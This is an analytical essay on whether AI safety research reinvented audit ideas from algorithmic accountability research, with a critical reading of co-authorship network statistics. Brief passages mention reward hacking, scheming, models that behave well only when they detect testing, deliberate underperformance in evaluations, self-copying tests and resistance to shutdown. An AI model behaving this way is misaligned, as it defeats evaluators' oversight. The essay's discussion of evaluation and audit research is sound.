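# Which ideas AI safety has reinvented from algorithmic accountability research

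## The two research communities and what counts as reinvention

Algorithmic accountability research is the study of how to expose harms from automated systems and make those responsible answer for them. AI safety research is work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend), tests for dangerous capabilities, and the governance of the leading developers. From about 2014, accountability researchers worked out who should audit automated systems, what access auditors need, and what developers must document. From about 2022, safety researchers proposed auditors, access levels and reports for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Many of the later proposals look much like the earlier ones.

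An idea found in both fields may be a case of reinvention, credited adaptation or common ancestry. In reinvention, safety researchers independently work out an answer that accountability researchers already had. In credited adaptation, they cite the accountability literature and change its idea for a new purpose. In common ancestry, both groups take the idea from the same older field, such as financial auditing. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of the idea's history and a stricter definition of reinvention than the everyday one.

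### Algorithmic accountability research

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) made an early proposal to audit algorithms in *Auditing Algorithms*, a paper for a meeting on data and discrimination. They based it on the audit study, a field experiment that social scientists use to detect discrimination. In one common design, researchers send employers matched résumés that differ only in a name suggesting the applicant's race, and then compare the replies. Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development had developed the audit study in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Sandvig and colleagues proposed using it on internet platforms such as Google and YouTube. The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, whereas an algorithm audit would usually examine one particular platform.

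Journalists and academics soon produced audits that the public noticed. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a score sold by the company Northpointe to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. ProPublica showed that the scores wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 2022). In 2018 *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, showed that systems for classifying faces by gender were much less accurate on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

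The field's main conferences both began in 2018. The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, now ACM FAccT, first met that February at New York University's law school, with 17 peer-reviewed papers and an expected audience of over 450. It grew out of a machine learning workshop on the same themes that had run for more than four years. Three weeks before that first meeting, two professional bodies for computing and AI research opened the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) in New Orleans. AIES covered a wider range of topics from the start, including value alignment, bias, regulation and job losses.

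### AI safety research

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the danger that a machine far more intelligent than people could destroy humanity. In 2016 Dario Amodei and co-authors turned such worries into a technical agenda with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It set out five problems:

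- negative side effects, where a system damages things that its objective leaves out;
- reward hacking, where it scores well without doing what its designers wanted;
- scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system when human checking is slow or expensive;
- safe exploration, or how a system can learn by trial without disastrous trials;
- robustness to distributional shift, meaning conditions unlike those of its training.

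All five concern the behaviour of a system. Who should inspect the company that builds it is not on the list.

That question arose with large language models. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, an American nonprofit, set up a team to test such models for dangerous capabilities, such as acquiring resources and copying themselves without human help. The team tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023, and later that year became a separate organisation, METR. Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. In November 2023 Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test advanced models. Between September 2023 and May 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a safety framework that ties capability thresholds to precautions the company commits to taking. An outsider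 who tests a company's model needs a mandate, access to the model and somebody to report to, and accountability researchers had been arguing about all of these for years.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) traces both fields to older work in the ethics of technology, the social study of science, and safety engineering, so some of the resemblance between them may come from shared sources rather than reinvention. According to the paper, AI safety widened into governance and system safety in response to critics who thought it neglected AI's effects on society. If so, at least some safety researchers knew what their critics were writing, which makes ignorance a somewhat weaker explanation for reinvention. A safety researcher could still have followed the dispute over existential risk closely without reading any papers on auditors' access.

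### What an audit is

An audit checks a system or organisation against stated expectations, standards or claims. Costanza-Chock and colleagues add that the auditor reports the findings to the company, the public, a regulator or a court. They sort audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited.

In a first-party audit, the developer audits its own system. In theory, its auditors have good access and a fair chance of getting problems fixed, but outsiders seldom see the results. An exception is Amazon's internal review of an experimental hiring algorithm, which made headlines in 2018. The review found that the algorithm discriminated against women, and Amazon abandoned it.

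A second-party audit is done by a contractor. The researchers Wilson and Mislove audited pymetrics, which screens job candidates, under a contract with the company. They examined its code and tested it on deliberately biased data. When pymetrics marketed the result as a "third-party audit", many members of the FAccT community objected in an open letter, because the company had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors.

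A third-party audit is done by someone with no contractual tie to the developer, as ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS was. Some writers use "third-party" for any outside evaluator, but under this stricter definition an organisation that tests a model under contract to the developer is a second party, even if its staff are independent-minded. The dispute over the pymetrics audit shows why the distinction is worth keeping.

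AI auditing was far from settled when safety researchers took up the subject. Of the 152 people who answered Costanza-Chock and colleagues' survey, 56 had taken part in an audit of an AI system, and Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute told them that AI auditing "isn't really a thing at this point". By 2022, the accountability literature contained many proposals and a fair number of real audits, but no generally accepted standard that a newcomer could copy or overlook.

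### A wider label: "AI ethics"

Most studies that count papers compare AI safety with "AI ethics", which is broader than algorithmic accountability. Roytburg and Miller treat accountability as one strand of AI ethics, alongside fairness and transparency. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) uses the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES, 1,775 papers, as its ethics collection. This is a reasonable shortcut, but it includes many papers that have nothing to do with audits. The AIES *Program Guide* (2018) lists papers on self-driving cars, the moral status of machines and robot navigation. It also lists Ryan Carey's "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework", which is about whether an AI system will let its operators shut it down. That paper's topic is AI safety, but sorting by venue classifies it as ethics.

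The difference matters for conclusions about audits. The rate of contact between AI safety and AI ethics might be low because AI ethics includes work on self-driving cars, which safety researchers had little use for. In that case, the low rate wouldn't show whether they read the auditing papers. A high rate can mislead too, because a safety paper that cites a mathematical definition of fairness counts as contact with AI ethics even though the citation has nothing to do with auditors.

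### Four tests for reinvention

The nearest thing to a published definition of reinvention between these fields is a remark by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh. They warn that when communities share venues but talk past one another, ideas from one may be "rediscovered" in the other "without cross-citation or learning". They offer this as a risk; their own scoring of papers measures how far each engages with the other field and combines the two fields' ideas. To apply the notion to a particular pair of texts, one needs something more definite. An idea counts as reinvented when four things are true of it:

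1. **Earlier statement.** Somebody in algorithmic accountability research had already set the idea out.
2. **Same substance.** The later proposal does the same job by much the same means, whatever its name.
3. **Availability.** The earlier text was public, and a reasonable search by the later authors would have found it.
4. **No credit.** The later authors did not acknowledge it.

If there is no earlier statement, the idea is new. Tests for whether a model deliberately underperforms when it recognises an evaluation are a plausible example, since a recidivism score can't behave this way. Sometimes accountability researchers did state the idea earlier, but had taken it from accountants or engineers. If safety researchers took it from the same source, the two versions share a common ancestor. This applies only to the inherited parts. Sandvig and colleagues inherited the audit study, but the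 switch from many landlords to a single platform was their own, so a later author could still reinvent it.

Whether two proposals are the same in substance is the hardest condition to judge, because the answer depends on how much detail their descriptions include. Two proposals will always match when described loosely enough ("an outsider should check") and never when described in full. A useful comparison falls in between and covers who does the checking, what access they have, what standard they apply and whom the check is meant to benefit. Proposals that share a name but differ on most of these points are separate ideas. "Audit," for example, can mean an experiment with fictitious résumés or an inspection of a developer's safety procedures.

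If the earlier text was unavailable, the two groups reached the idea independently. That will seldom be the conclusion here, because the earlier work appeared years before, in public proceedings. The communities had also met. At the first AIES conference, a session on value alignment ran immediately before one on bias and fairness, with the same chair, and the sponsors included the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, both of which worry about catastrophe from AI. Attending the same conference does not prove that either group read the other's papers, but it makes it hard to argue that accountability research was out of reach.

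Later authors who credited an idea to earlier work adapted or borrowed it rather than reinventing it. The credit has to be for that specific idea. Citing *Gender Shades* as evidence that AI can be biased, for example, does not credit anyone's proposal about how to choose auditors.

Even when all four conditions hold, a bibliography can show that credit is missing but not whether the authors thought of the idea independently or learned it from the earlier literature, directly or at third hand, and left the source out. The sociologist Robert Merton described both possibilities.

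### Multiple discovery and forgotten sources

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, observed that the history of science records thousands of cases in which scientists independently made similar discoveries, which he called "multiples". Some are nearly simultaneous; in others a scientist unknowingly repeats a discovery made years earlier. Merton argued that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn to the problem. He noted with some amusement that people had been rediscovering the existence of multiples for centuries while barely advancing the idea. He had gone further in an earlier paper, writing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a University of Turku blog post).

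Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched over 40 million journal articles for papers that independently displaced the same older reference, and treated such papers as functionally equivalent. They found that breakthroughs do tend to come as multiples. But the distribution has a long tail, so it does not fit Merton's Poisson model, in which very large clusters of rediscovery should be extremely rare.

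In AI, too, resemblance alone is poor evidence of copying. Anyone who must check a company's claims about a system the company controls will soon think of outside inspectors, and then of what the inspectors should be allowed to see. But this argument is weaker for governance proposals than for discoveries in physics, because people designing an audit regime have many choices, while astronomers have no choice about where a planet is. The more of these choices two proposals share, the less plausible it is that chance and common circumstances explain the resemblance.

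Merton's other notion is obliteration by incorporation, which *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) defines as the loss of the sources of ideas, methods or findings when these pass anonymously into accepted knowledge. Merton thought many such cases harmless because knowledgeable colleagues recognise the debt without a footnote, but that depends on the colleagues having the same education. A FAccT regular who meets the phrase "model card" (a structured report on a model) will probably think of the 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and co-authors that introduced it, while a reader who came to AI through the safety literature may take it for ordinary company jargon and not realise it has a source.

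Reinvention and obliteration both leave the earlier work uncited. Reinvention means the later authors never learned of that work, whereas obliteration means they absorbed the idea, perhaps without knowing its source. Vocabulary can help distinguish the two. If a safety paper uses a distinctive term from accountability research without citing it, the idea probably came from that research. Reinvention is more likely when the paper describes the same arrangement in its own words and argues for it from scratch. The wording is not conclusive evidence, because authors sometimes rename ideas they have read.

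## Four explanations of the resemblance

The resemblance has four possible explanations. Safety researchers may have reinvented the older ideas, or both groups may have taken them from a common source. The safety version may also serve a different purpose from the older one and draw little from it. Finally, the two groups may overlap, with ideas passing between them through shared authors and events. Few writers have argued for any of the four as a history of AI auditing, so the case for each rests largely on work about other questions, especially the long dispute over which of AI's harms deserve attention first.

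### Uncredited reinvention

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who warned that ideas might be "rediscovered" across the divide, see AI ethics and AI safety as competitors for funding and public attention. They distinguish four ways in which people deal with the tension:

- Radical confrontation, in which people try to discredit the other side. At its best this brings out whose evidence counts and why. At its worst it consists of personal attacks and hasty blog posts that put newcomers off.
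- Disengagement, in which researchers decline to discuss the disagreement, often in the name of neutrality or of getting on with technical work.
- Compartmentalized coexistence, in which the two groups share conferences and committees but divide the labour cleanly ("you handle fairness, we handle alignment").
- Critical bridging, in which they map their disagreements openly and work together where they can, for instance by designing evaluations jointly. This is the mode Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend.

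Their remark about rediscovery concerns coexistence, and they give no example. A clean division of labour could lead to rediscovery because it gives each group a reason not to read the other's papers, even on a problem they share, such as how to inspect a company that doesn't want to be inspected. Disengagement should have the same effect. Confrontation is less likely to, since a hostile critic has to read at least some of what the other side writes.

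There is good evidence that safety researchers and accountability researchers read different things. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes safety researchers as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Research papers, web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions hold it together. In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Shazeda Ahmed listed the community's canonical books as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, none of which explains how to audit a hiring algorithm.

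According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers in natural language processing are frustrated with newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. They say the newcomers don't engage with mainstream academic venues and so tend to "reinvent" existing methods. David Krueger, an AI professor, told the publication that one reason safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in such venues was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." None of this concerns auditing, but it makes reinvention there more believable.

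The best-known critics of AI safety mostly make a different complaint, about priorities. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, took three of the five problems in the 2016 agenda and matched each with real cases. For safe exploration, they chose two fatal crashes, involving an Uber test car in Arizona and a Tesla in Florida. Uber's managers could review how its test drivers behaved, but US crash investigators found that the managers rarely did so, and blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". For scalable oversight, Raji and Dobbe chose IBM's cancer adviser, on which a Houston hospital had spent $62 million over five years. IBM had trained it on guidelines and journal articles because privacy law prevented the use of patient records. The system did not adjust when a new drug changed how doctors treat lung cancer, based on results that included only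 four lung cancer patients.

Raji and Dobbe criticize safety researchers for defining failure by a designer's intentions and neglecting the managers, drivers and doctors around the machine. They do not accuse anyone of taking ideas without credit. Their paper appeared online in 2024, but its newest references date from 2020, so they could hardly have made that accusation about the later auditing proposals.

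Lazar and Nelson (2023), in the *Science* editorial *AI safety on whose terms?*, called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued for a sociotechnical approach, which studies a system together with the people, institutions and incentives around it. They came closest to the question of credit when they appealed to "years of sociotechnical research" on how unchecked technology serves power and profit, a line quoted in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*. The line implies that safety researchers should heed older findings, but it doesn't claim that those researchers took older proposals.

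Ahmed and colleagues state that they will not examine parallel communities in depth, so their study largely leaves out the intellectual debts between them. In the Overthink interview, Ahmed said that people had worked on bias "for many years before such a community existed". This establishes that the work on bias came first, as reinvention requires, but not what the later community knew about it. She also recalled that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation popular with safety researchers, used to present the field as one where everybody was working on ethics and nobody on existential risk. People who believed this knew that the other field existed, but had little reason to look there for help because they had already classed it as being about something else.

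The case that AI safety reinvented auditing therefore rests on a reconstruction of events. Accountability researchers had already published answers, but safety researchers learned from different texts, published in different venues and thought of ethics as a separate subject. When they needed outside inspectors, they reasoned from the problem and reached similar conclusions.

### Common ancestry

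AI safety and algorithmic accountability researchers could both have copied ideas from older fields even if they read separate literatures. Two people who have never heard of each other will write similar audit rules if both have studied how accountants work.

Work in both fields draws on older industries and engineering disciplines. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by nearly fifty authors for outside audits of leading AI companies, calls for "quickly importing best practices from more mature industries", including financial auditing and security testing. In accountability research, Raji and Dobbe drew on the work of crash investigators. Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responded to an international report on AI safety from the standpoint of system safety, a branch of engineering. *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*,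 a reading list from the research institute Data & Society, which studies the social effects of technology, also points to a long history of sociotechnical thinking in safety engineering.

The idea that an inspector should examine the whole organisation is at least as likely to come from a shared source as from reinvention. Raji and Dobbe concluded from the crash reports that technology alone seldom causes a failure. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine entire companies, because a sound test of one component can give a misleading picture of everything around it. Transport investigators had already been examining the company as well as the broken part for decades, and Brundage and colleagues drew their lessons from older industries.

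Brundage and colleagues are making a proposal, however, not writing their field's history. The claim that shared sources explain the resemblance is again a reconstruction, and its weakness is that an old idea can reach safety research through a newer field. A safety researcher might first meet the rules of financial auditing in a FAccT paper and then cite accountants, who carry more authority with companies and governments. Manuscript scholars face a similar problem when two copies agree. They look for shared errors, since two scribes seldom make the same odd mistake independently. The equivalent here would be a change that accountability researchers made to the practice they borrowed. If the safety version contains that change too, it probably did not come directly from accountancy.

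### A new object

A third explanation is that the resemblance is superficial, because the thing being inspected has changed. Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and his co-authors gave early reasons for this view in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). They noted that developers already tested models for bias, toxicity and truthfulness, and recommended adding two kinds of test. Dangerous capability evaluations would test whether a model can, for example, carry out a cyberattack or manipulate people. Alignment evaluations would test whether it is inclined to use such abilities to cause harm. They also warned that a model that detects that it is being tested might behave well only during the test.

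In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cut exhaust fumes only during them. Volkswagen did this deliberately, so investigators could look for the instructions and for whoever gave them. But an AI model might learn in training to behave differently when tested, without anybody having intended it. Auditors of hiring or policing software had no reason to develop methods for that.

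The 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues is broader. They want audits to cover deliberate misuse, systems that pursue the wrong goal or are unreliable, theft of models and user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They add that a company's own use of a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. The older methods are hard to apply to an unreleased model. An outsider can send test queries to a public website or collect the risk scores that a court has used, but has no such access to a model that exists only inside a company.

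Some parts of the proposal don't depend on the new object, though. At the top of the proposal's four-level scale of assurance, auditors could rule out serious "deception by the auditee". The auditee is the company, and companies were misleading auditors long before AI. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. Such rules work the same way for a chatbot as for a résumé filter. So the argument from a new object is strong for tests and some kinds of access, but weak for who should do the auditing.

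Published research in the two fields differs. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics. Harms that affect society directly came up in 11% of safety papers and 78% of ethics papers. Most of these papers are technical, and policy proposals such as *Frontier AI Auditing* are usually published elsewhere. The figures are therefore better evidence about the research environment in which safety researchers took up auditing than about the auditing proposals themselves.

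Silva and Oduro would not accept the new object as an excuse. They argue that defining safety by weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control means deciding whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as bias. They point out that most companies' safety frameworks set no threshold at which racial discrimination would oblige the company to act. NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions, covering discrimination in some form. The objection has force because a general-purpose model that can help with a cyberattack can also rank job applicants. Its new abilities explain why safety researchers added tests, but not why anyone would leave out the old ones.

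### One continuous literature

The first three explanations assume that AI safety and algorithmic accountability are separate literatures. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give reasons to doubt this in *What Is AI Safety?*. They consider a simple definition of AI safety as research that aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. Under this definition, both *Gender Shades* and a test of whether a chatbot can help make a bioweapon count as AI safety. They concede that people in the field tend to describe it differently, either in terms of catastrophes from future systems or as a branch of safety engineering. But they argue that the simple definition would be the best one to have, partly because it shows that work on bias and privacy is continuous with work the field has treated as central.

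Others want to keep the narrower meaning. One person quoted by Semafor objected to using one term for both the extinction of humanity and whether an image generator shows enough Muslim women in headscarves. Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss what the term should mean, not how ideas about audits spread. Supporting the claim that those ideas passed freely within one literature requires tracing how people and papers moved.

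Some researchers certainly crossed over between the two fields. At FAccT in 2024, Stephen Casper, a safety researcher at MIT, and co-authors argued for giving auditors deeper access to models. Casper also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, by Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025), including Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute, aims to extend safety work with sociotechnical ideas. It cites Lazar and Nelson, and Selbst, for those ideas, so it is a clear case of credited adaptation. By Roytburg and Miller's keyword count, about half the authors with two or more relevant papers had worked in both fields, though a few shared terms are enough to qualify.

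Ideas also changed as they moved between the fields. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, report on a meeting at Stanford in November 2023 between safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT presented an argument based on a theorem that he and Simon Zhuang had proved. If a person cares about several independent things and a machine optimises a measure that covers only some of them, then under mild assumptions the machine will eventually sacrifice the omitted things so thoroughly that the person is worse off without limit. The same mathematics applies if each thing stands for the interests of a different person, so a system whose designers ignore somebody's interests will make that person worse off, rather than merely fail to benefit them.

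Accountability researchers had long argued that the people a system affects should have a say in its design, and here a piece of safety theory supported them. Members of the audience replied that the conclusion might not hold if the interests are connected, as they usually are. The meeting is evidence for both sides on the question of continuity. The two groups talked, but the organisers' purpose was to put them in conversation, which would have been unnecessary if they had already been one group.

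### Where the explanations disagree

Two checks help distinguish these explanations. The reference lists of the later papers mostly show who is credited for the idea, and reading the paired ideas side by side shows whether they are the same in substance.

The hardest question is whether missing credit did any harm. It would have harmed the work if safety researchers repeated a mistake that accountability researchers had already warned against. Showing this requires evidence of the mistake and the earlier warning, and some reason to think that reading the warning would have helped. Missing credit could also harm the uncredited researchers, even when the later work is excellent, if grants and seats on advisory bodies go to people known for inventing something.

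| Explanation | Whom do safety researchers credit? | Are the paired ideas the same in substance? | Did missing credit do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncredited reinvention | Nobody in accountability research, at least for this idea | Yes, in most of the design choices | Yes: known mistakes recur and earlier authors lose recognition |
| Common ancestry | Accountants, engineers or regulators, whom accountability researchers credit too | Yes in the inherited parts; each group's additions differ | Little, unless accountability researchers had found flaws in the inherited practice |
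| A new object | Accountability researchers for background, if at all | Only in name or broad outline | Little, since the older answers would not have solved the new problem |
| One continuous literature | Accountability researchers, for the idea itself, with citations running both ways | Yes, with changes that the later authors explain | Little, since little credit is missing |

Counting missing citations cannot show which explanation is right, because only the last one rules out missing citations as a general pattern. Different parts of a proposal may also need different explanations. Ancestry explains well enough why Brundage and colleagues recommend a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the American board that oversees company accounts. Their concern with models that do harm before release comes from the new object. Their rules on auditors' financial ties could have come from accountancy,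 accountability research or common sense.

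## What citation and co-authorship data show

Frequent co-authorship and citation between accountability research and AI safety would suggest that they form one continuous literature, while little of either would suggest that safety researchers reinvented the older proposals. Roytburg and Miller mapped who writes papers with whom, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared what the papers are about. Neither of these large studies counts citations between the fields, so that evidence has to come from individual reference lists, such as the one in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

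### A map of co-authors

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, published from 2020 to 2025. Four cover machine learning or AI in general and five cover natural language processing. The other three are FAccT, AIES and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences, had not yet come out.

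They first searched the collection for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "shutdown problem", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". This left 11,831 papers, many of them irrelevant. On a trial set of 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords matched 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41% and 56%. So they then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each title and abstract and reject any paper whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. About a fifth of the papers came from FAccT and AIES.

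The second filter seems to have worked well. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, which matched one person's judgment on 109 and the other's on 113. The two people agreed with each other on 111. The paper reports this last result as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but that is just 111 divided by 120. A true kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance and would be lower.

Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by dividing the number of safety keywords in each by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. A paper that scored 1 counted as purely safety, 0 as purely ethics, and anything in between as mixed. They found 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They scored each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers together, so somebody with nine safety papers and one ethics paper counts as mixed. This is why fewer than a tenth of the papers are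 mixed, but 51% of the authors with two or more papers are (2,328 of 4,564).

This sorting works less well for audits than for most topics. "AI governance", "AI regulation" and "algorithmic audit" are all ethics keywords. The instructions to the language model likewise put governance and accountability under ethics and limited safety to technical challenges. A safety institute's proposal for inspecting AI companies could therefore easily count as an ethics paper. "Testing" and "validation" are safety keywords, so a study that tests a hiring algorithm for racial bias may count as partly about safety. The network is useful for studying the two fields as a whole, but poorly suited to identifying who wrote about auditors.

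### What the 83.1% figure counts

Roytburg and Miller's main result concerns homophily, measured here as the share of co-authorship links that join authors from the same field. Two authors are linked if they wrote at least one paper together. The analysis excludes authors with only one paper, because including them would make the network too sparse to analyse. Overall homophily was 83.1%. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5% were with another safety author, and the same figure for ethics was 68.2%.

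According to Roytburg and Miller, this means that over four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". But half the authors in the network are mixed, and the paper doesn't explain what happened to them. One can work it out from the three percentages. Suppose that the calculation recognises only safety–safety, ethics–ethics and safety–ethics links. For every safety–ethics link there must then be 0.735 / 0.265 = 2.774 safety–safety links and 0.682 / 0.318 = 2.145 ethics–ethics links. The overall share within a field is

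(2.774 + 2.145) / (2.774 + 2.145 + 1) = 83.1%,

which is the published figure. The same sum reproduces, to within rounding, the other homophily results in the paper. There is no room in it for a separate class of links to mixed authors.

So Roytburg and Miller must either have dropped the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. Dropping them would have left no links between the fields. An author is purely safety only if all their papers are, and the same goes for ethics, so a paper written by one of each would have to be purely safety and purely ethics at once, which is impossible. About 17% of the links cross between fields, so the mixed authors must be in the data, presumably on whichever side most of their keywords fell. This assumes that the links come from the 6,442 filtered papers, as the description of the method implies. If so, many of the authors behind the 83.1% had published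 on both subjects, and "exclusively focused" is the wrong description of them.

Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, in which two papers are linked if they share an author. The table shows how 100 links in each network would divide, based on the published percentages.

| | Network of authors | Network of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety–safety links | 47 | 25 |
| Ethics–ethics links | 36 | 46 |
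| Safety–ethics links | 17 | 29 |
| Share within one field | 83.1% | 71.2% |
| Share within one field if links ignored the field | about 51% | about 52% |

The last row shows the baseline expected if the ends of the links were paired at random, with each field keeping its share of them. Both networks are well above that baseline, so the separation is real. In the author network, however, part of it comes from the method, because co-authors share at least one paper and that paper counts towards both their labels. This would raise agreement between co-authors even if field had no effect on who worked together. If every author had three papers, any two co-authors shared exactly one, and a coin toss decided whether each paper was about safety or ethics, labelling authors by the majority of their papers would give two co-authors the same label 62.5% of the time. The figure would be higher if they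 shared two of the three.

The significance tests do not correct for this. Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with versions in which they had either shuffled the labels among authors or rewired the links at random, and homophily was far higher in the real network (p well below 0.01). But both procedures remove the built-in resemblance between co-authors along with any real preference for one's own field, so a large network would probably pass the tests even without such a preference. Shuffling the labels among papers and then recalculating each author's label would have been a better test.

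The network of papers doesn't have this problem, because each paper gets its label from its own text. In that network, more than half of the links involving a safety paper connect it to an ethics paper. Roytburg and Miller attribute the lower homophily to a few authors who write in both fields and so connect whole groups of papers. They may be right, but the explanation hardly matters for the spread of ideas, since an author who has written on fairness audits still knows about them when writing on dangerous capabilities.

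### How much depends on a few people

According to Roytburg and Miller, most of those connections depend on very few people. They paired safety authors with ethics authors and found the shortest chain of co-authors linking each pair. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of these chains, and the best-connected 5% on 88.1%. Their abstract refers to 5% "of papers", but they ranked authors.

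These percentages are less striking when compared with those from the shuffled networks. When Roytburg and Miller assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% of authors still lay on 86.4% of the chains. The difference from the actual figure of 88.1% is statistically significant at the 5% level, but it is less than two percentage points. In any network of this kind, a few people have far more collaborators than the rest, and the shortest chain between almost any two groups runs through them. When Roytburg and Miller rewired the links, keeping only the number that each author had, the figure fell to 77.0%, which means a small minority still lay on most of the chains.

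Roytburg and Miller also removed the best-connected authors to see how fragile the connection was. After they took out 200, the share of chains running through the top 5% fell from 88.1% to 50.8%. The same removal reduced the share further in the comparison networks, from 86.4% to 47.5% with shuffled labels and from 77.0% to 18.3% with rewired links, although Roytburg and Miller describe the loss of connectivity as much faster in the real network. When they published the study in July 2026, in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI, the abstract no longer included the sentence about removing authors, but it kept the one about 5% of papers. A more persuasive result is that homophily among authors rose from 83.1% to 90.7% when they removed the 400 best-connected people, which suggests that prominent researchers do account for many of the links between the fields.

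A chain of at most five co-authorship steps connects 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with the 21.5% expected if the field labels were random. The figure is 23.6% for two safety authors and 15.0% for two ethics authors, so an ethics author is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a randomly chosen safety author than of another ethics author. By seven steps, the gap between cross-field pairs and the average for pairs within a field shrinks to one percentage point and is no longer significant. These distances seem too small to stop a proposal about auditors from passing between the fields.

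Co-authorship is only indirect evidence about reinvention. Roytburg and Miller chose it because writing a paper together shows full engagement with a colleague's work, whereas people cite for many reasons and citations run in one direction. They acknowledge that their results measure social and institutional separation, and that ideas may still pass between people who never collaborate. But the direction of a citation is useful for working out who borrowed from whom. People also seldom write papers with everyone whose ideas they use. If a safety researcher adopts a proposal from a FAccT paper and cites it, a co-authorship network does not record the borrowing.

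The choice of conferences and years also leaves out much of the writing one would need to compare. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they have not been peer reviewed, many later reappear as conference papers, and nobody could search all of them. These are sensible reasons, but safety researchers publish many of their audit proposals as preprints or institute reports. Shevlane and co-authors' 2023 paper on extreme risks, for instance, circulated as a preprint. On the accountability side, the data begin in 2020, too late to include *Gender Shades* or the paper that introduced model cards.

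### Shared subjects

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,770 ethics papers, 833 from AIES and 937 from FAccT. AI safety has no comparable conference of its own, so they took 383 safety papers from an earlier review and gathered another 1,397 from individual researchers and 35 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, METR, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Britain's AI Security Institute. The resulting set of 1,780 safety papers includes the preprints and institute papers that the co-authorship study leaves out, but it still excludes blog posts and the online forums where safety researchers do much of their arguing.

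One of the two authors then read the title and abstract of every paper and assigned it up to three risks and up to three remedies. The ethics lists had 60 kinds of risk and 79 kinds of remedy, and the safety lists had 56 and 70. To find overlap, the same author applied both fields' lists to every paper and noted when a safety paper received an ethics category or an ethics paper received a safety category.

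Seven kinds of risk turned up in both fields:

- systems that nobody can interpret or explain;
- mistaken assumptions about what a system should do or is able to do;
- unreliable benchmarks and results that others cannot reproduce;
- inadequate governance;
- secrecy about training data;
- data that change after training;
- malicious use.

The two fields often approach the same risk with different aims. Ethics papers treat governance mainly as a way to establish who is liable when a system does harm, while safety papers focus more on keeping the system reliable throughout its life. Researchers in both fields worry about poor benchmarks, but ethics researchers want to measure fairness and safety researchers want to measure dangerous or uncontrollable abilities. Involving affected people in research is common in ethics papers but almost absent from safety papers, and only safety papers covered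 monitoring a model's written reasoning.

Audits are part of the overlap, though under different names. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list "algorithmic audits" among the ethics remedies, and for safety they point to risk assessments and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They regard these as related ways of tracing and reducing harm. Whether they are the same idea depends on who carries them out and who sees the results, details that abstracts seldom include.

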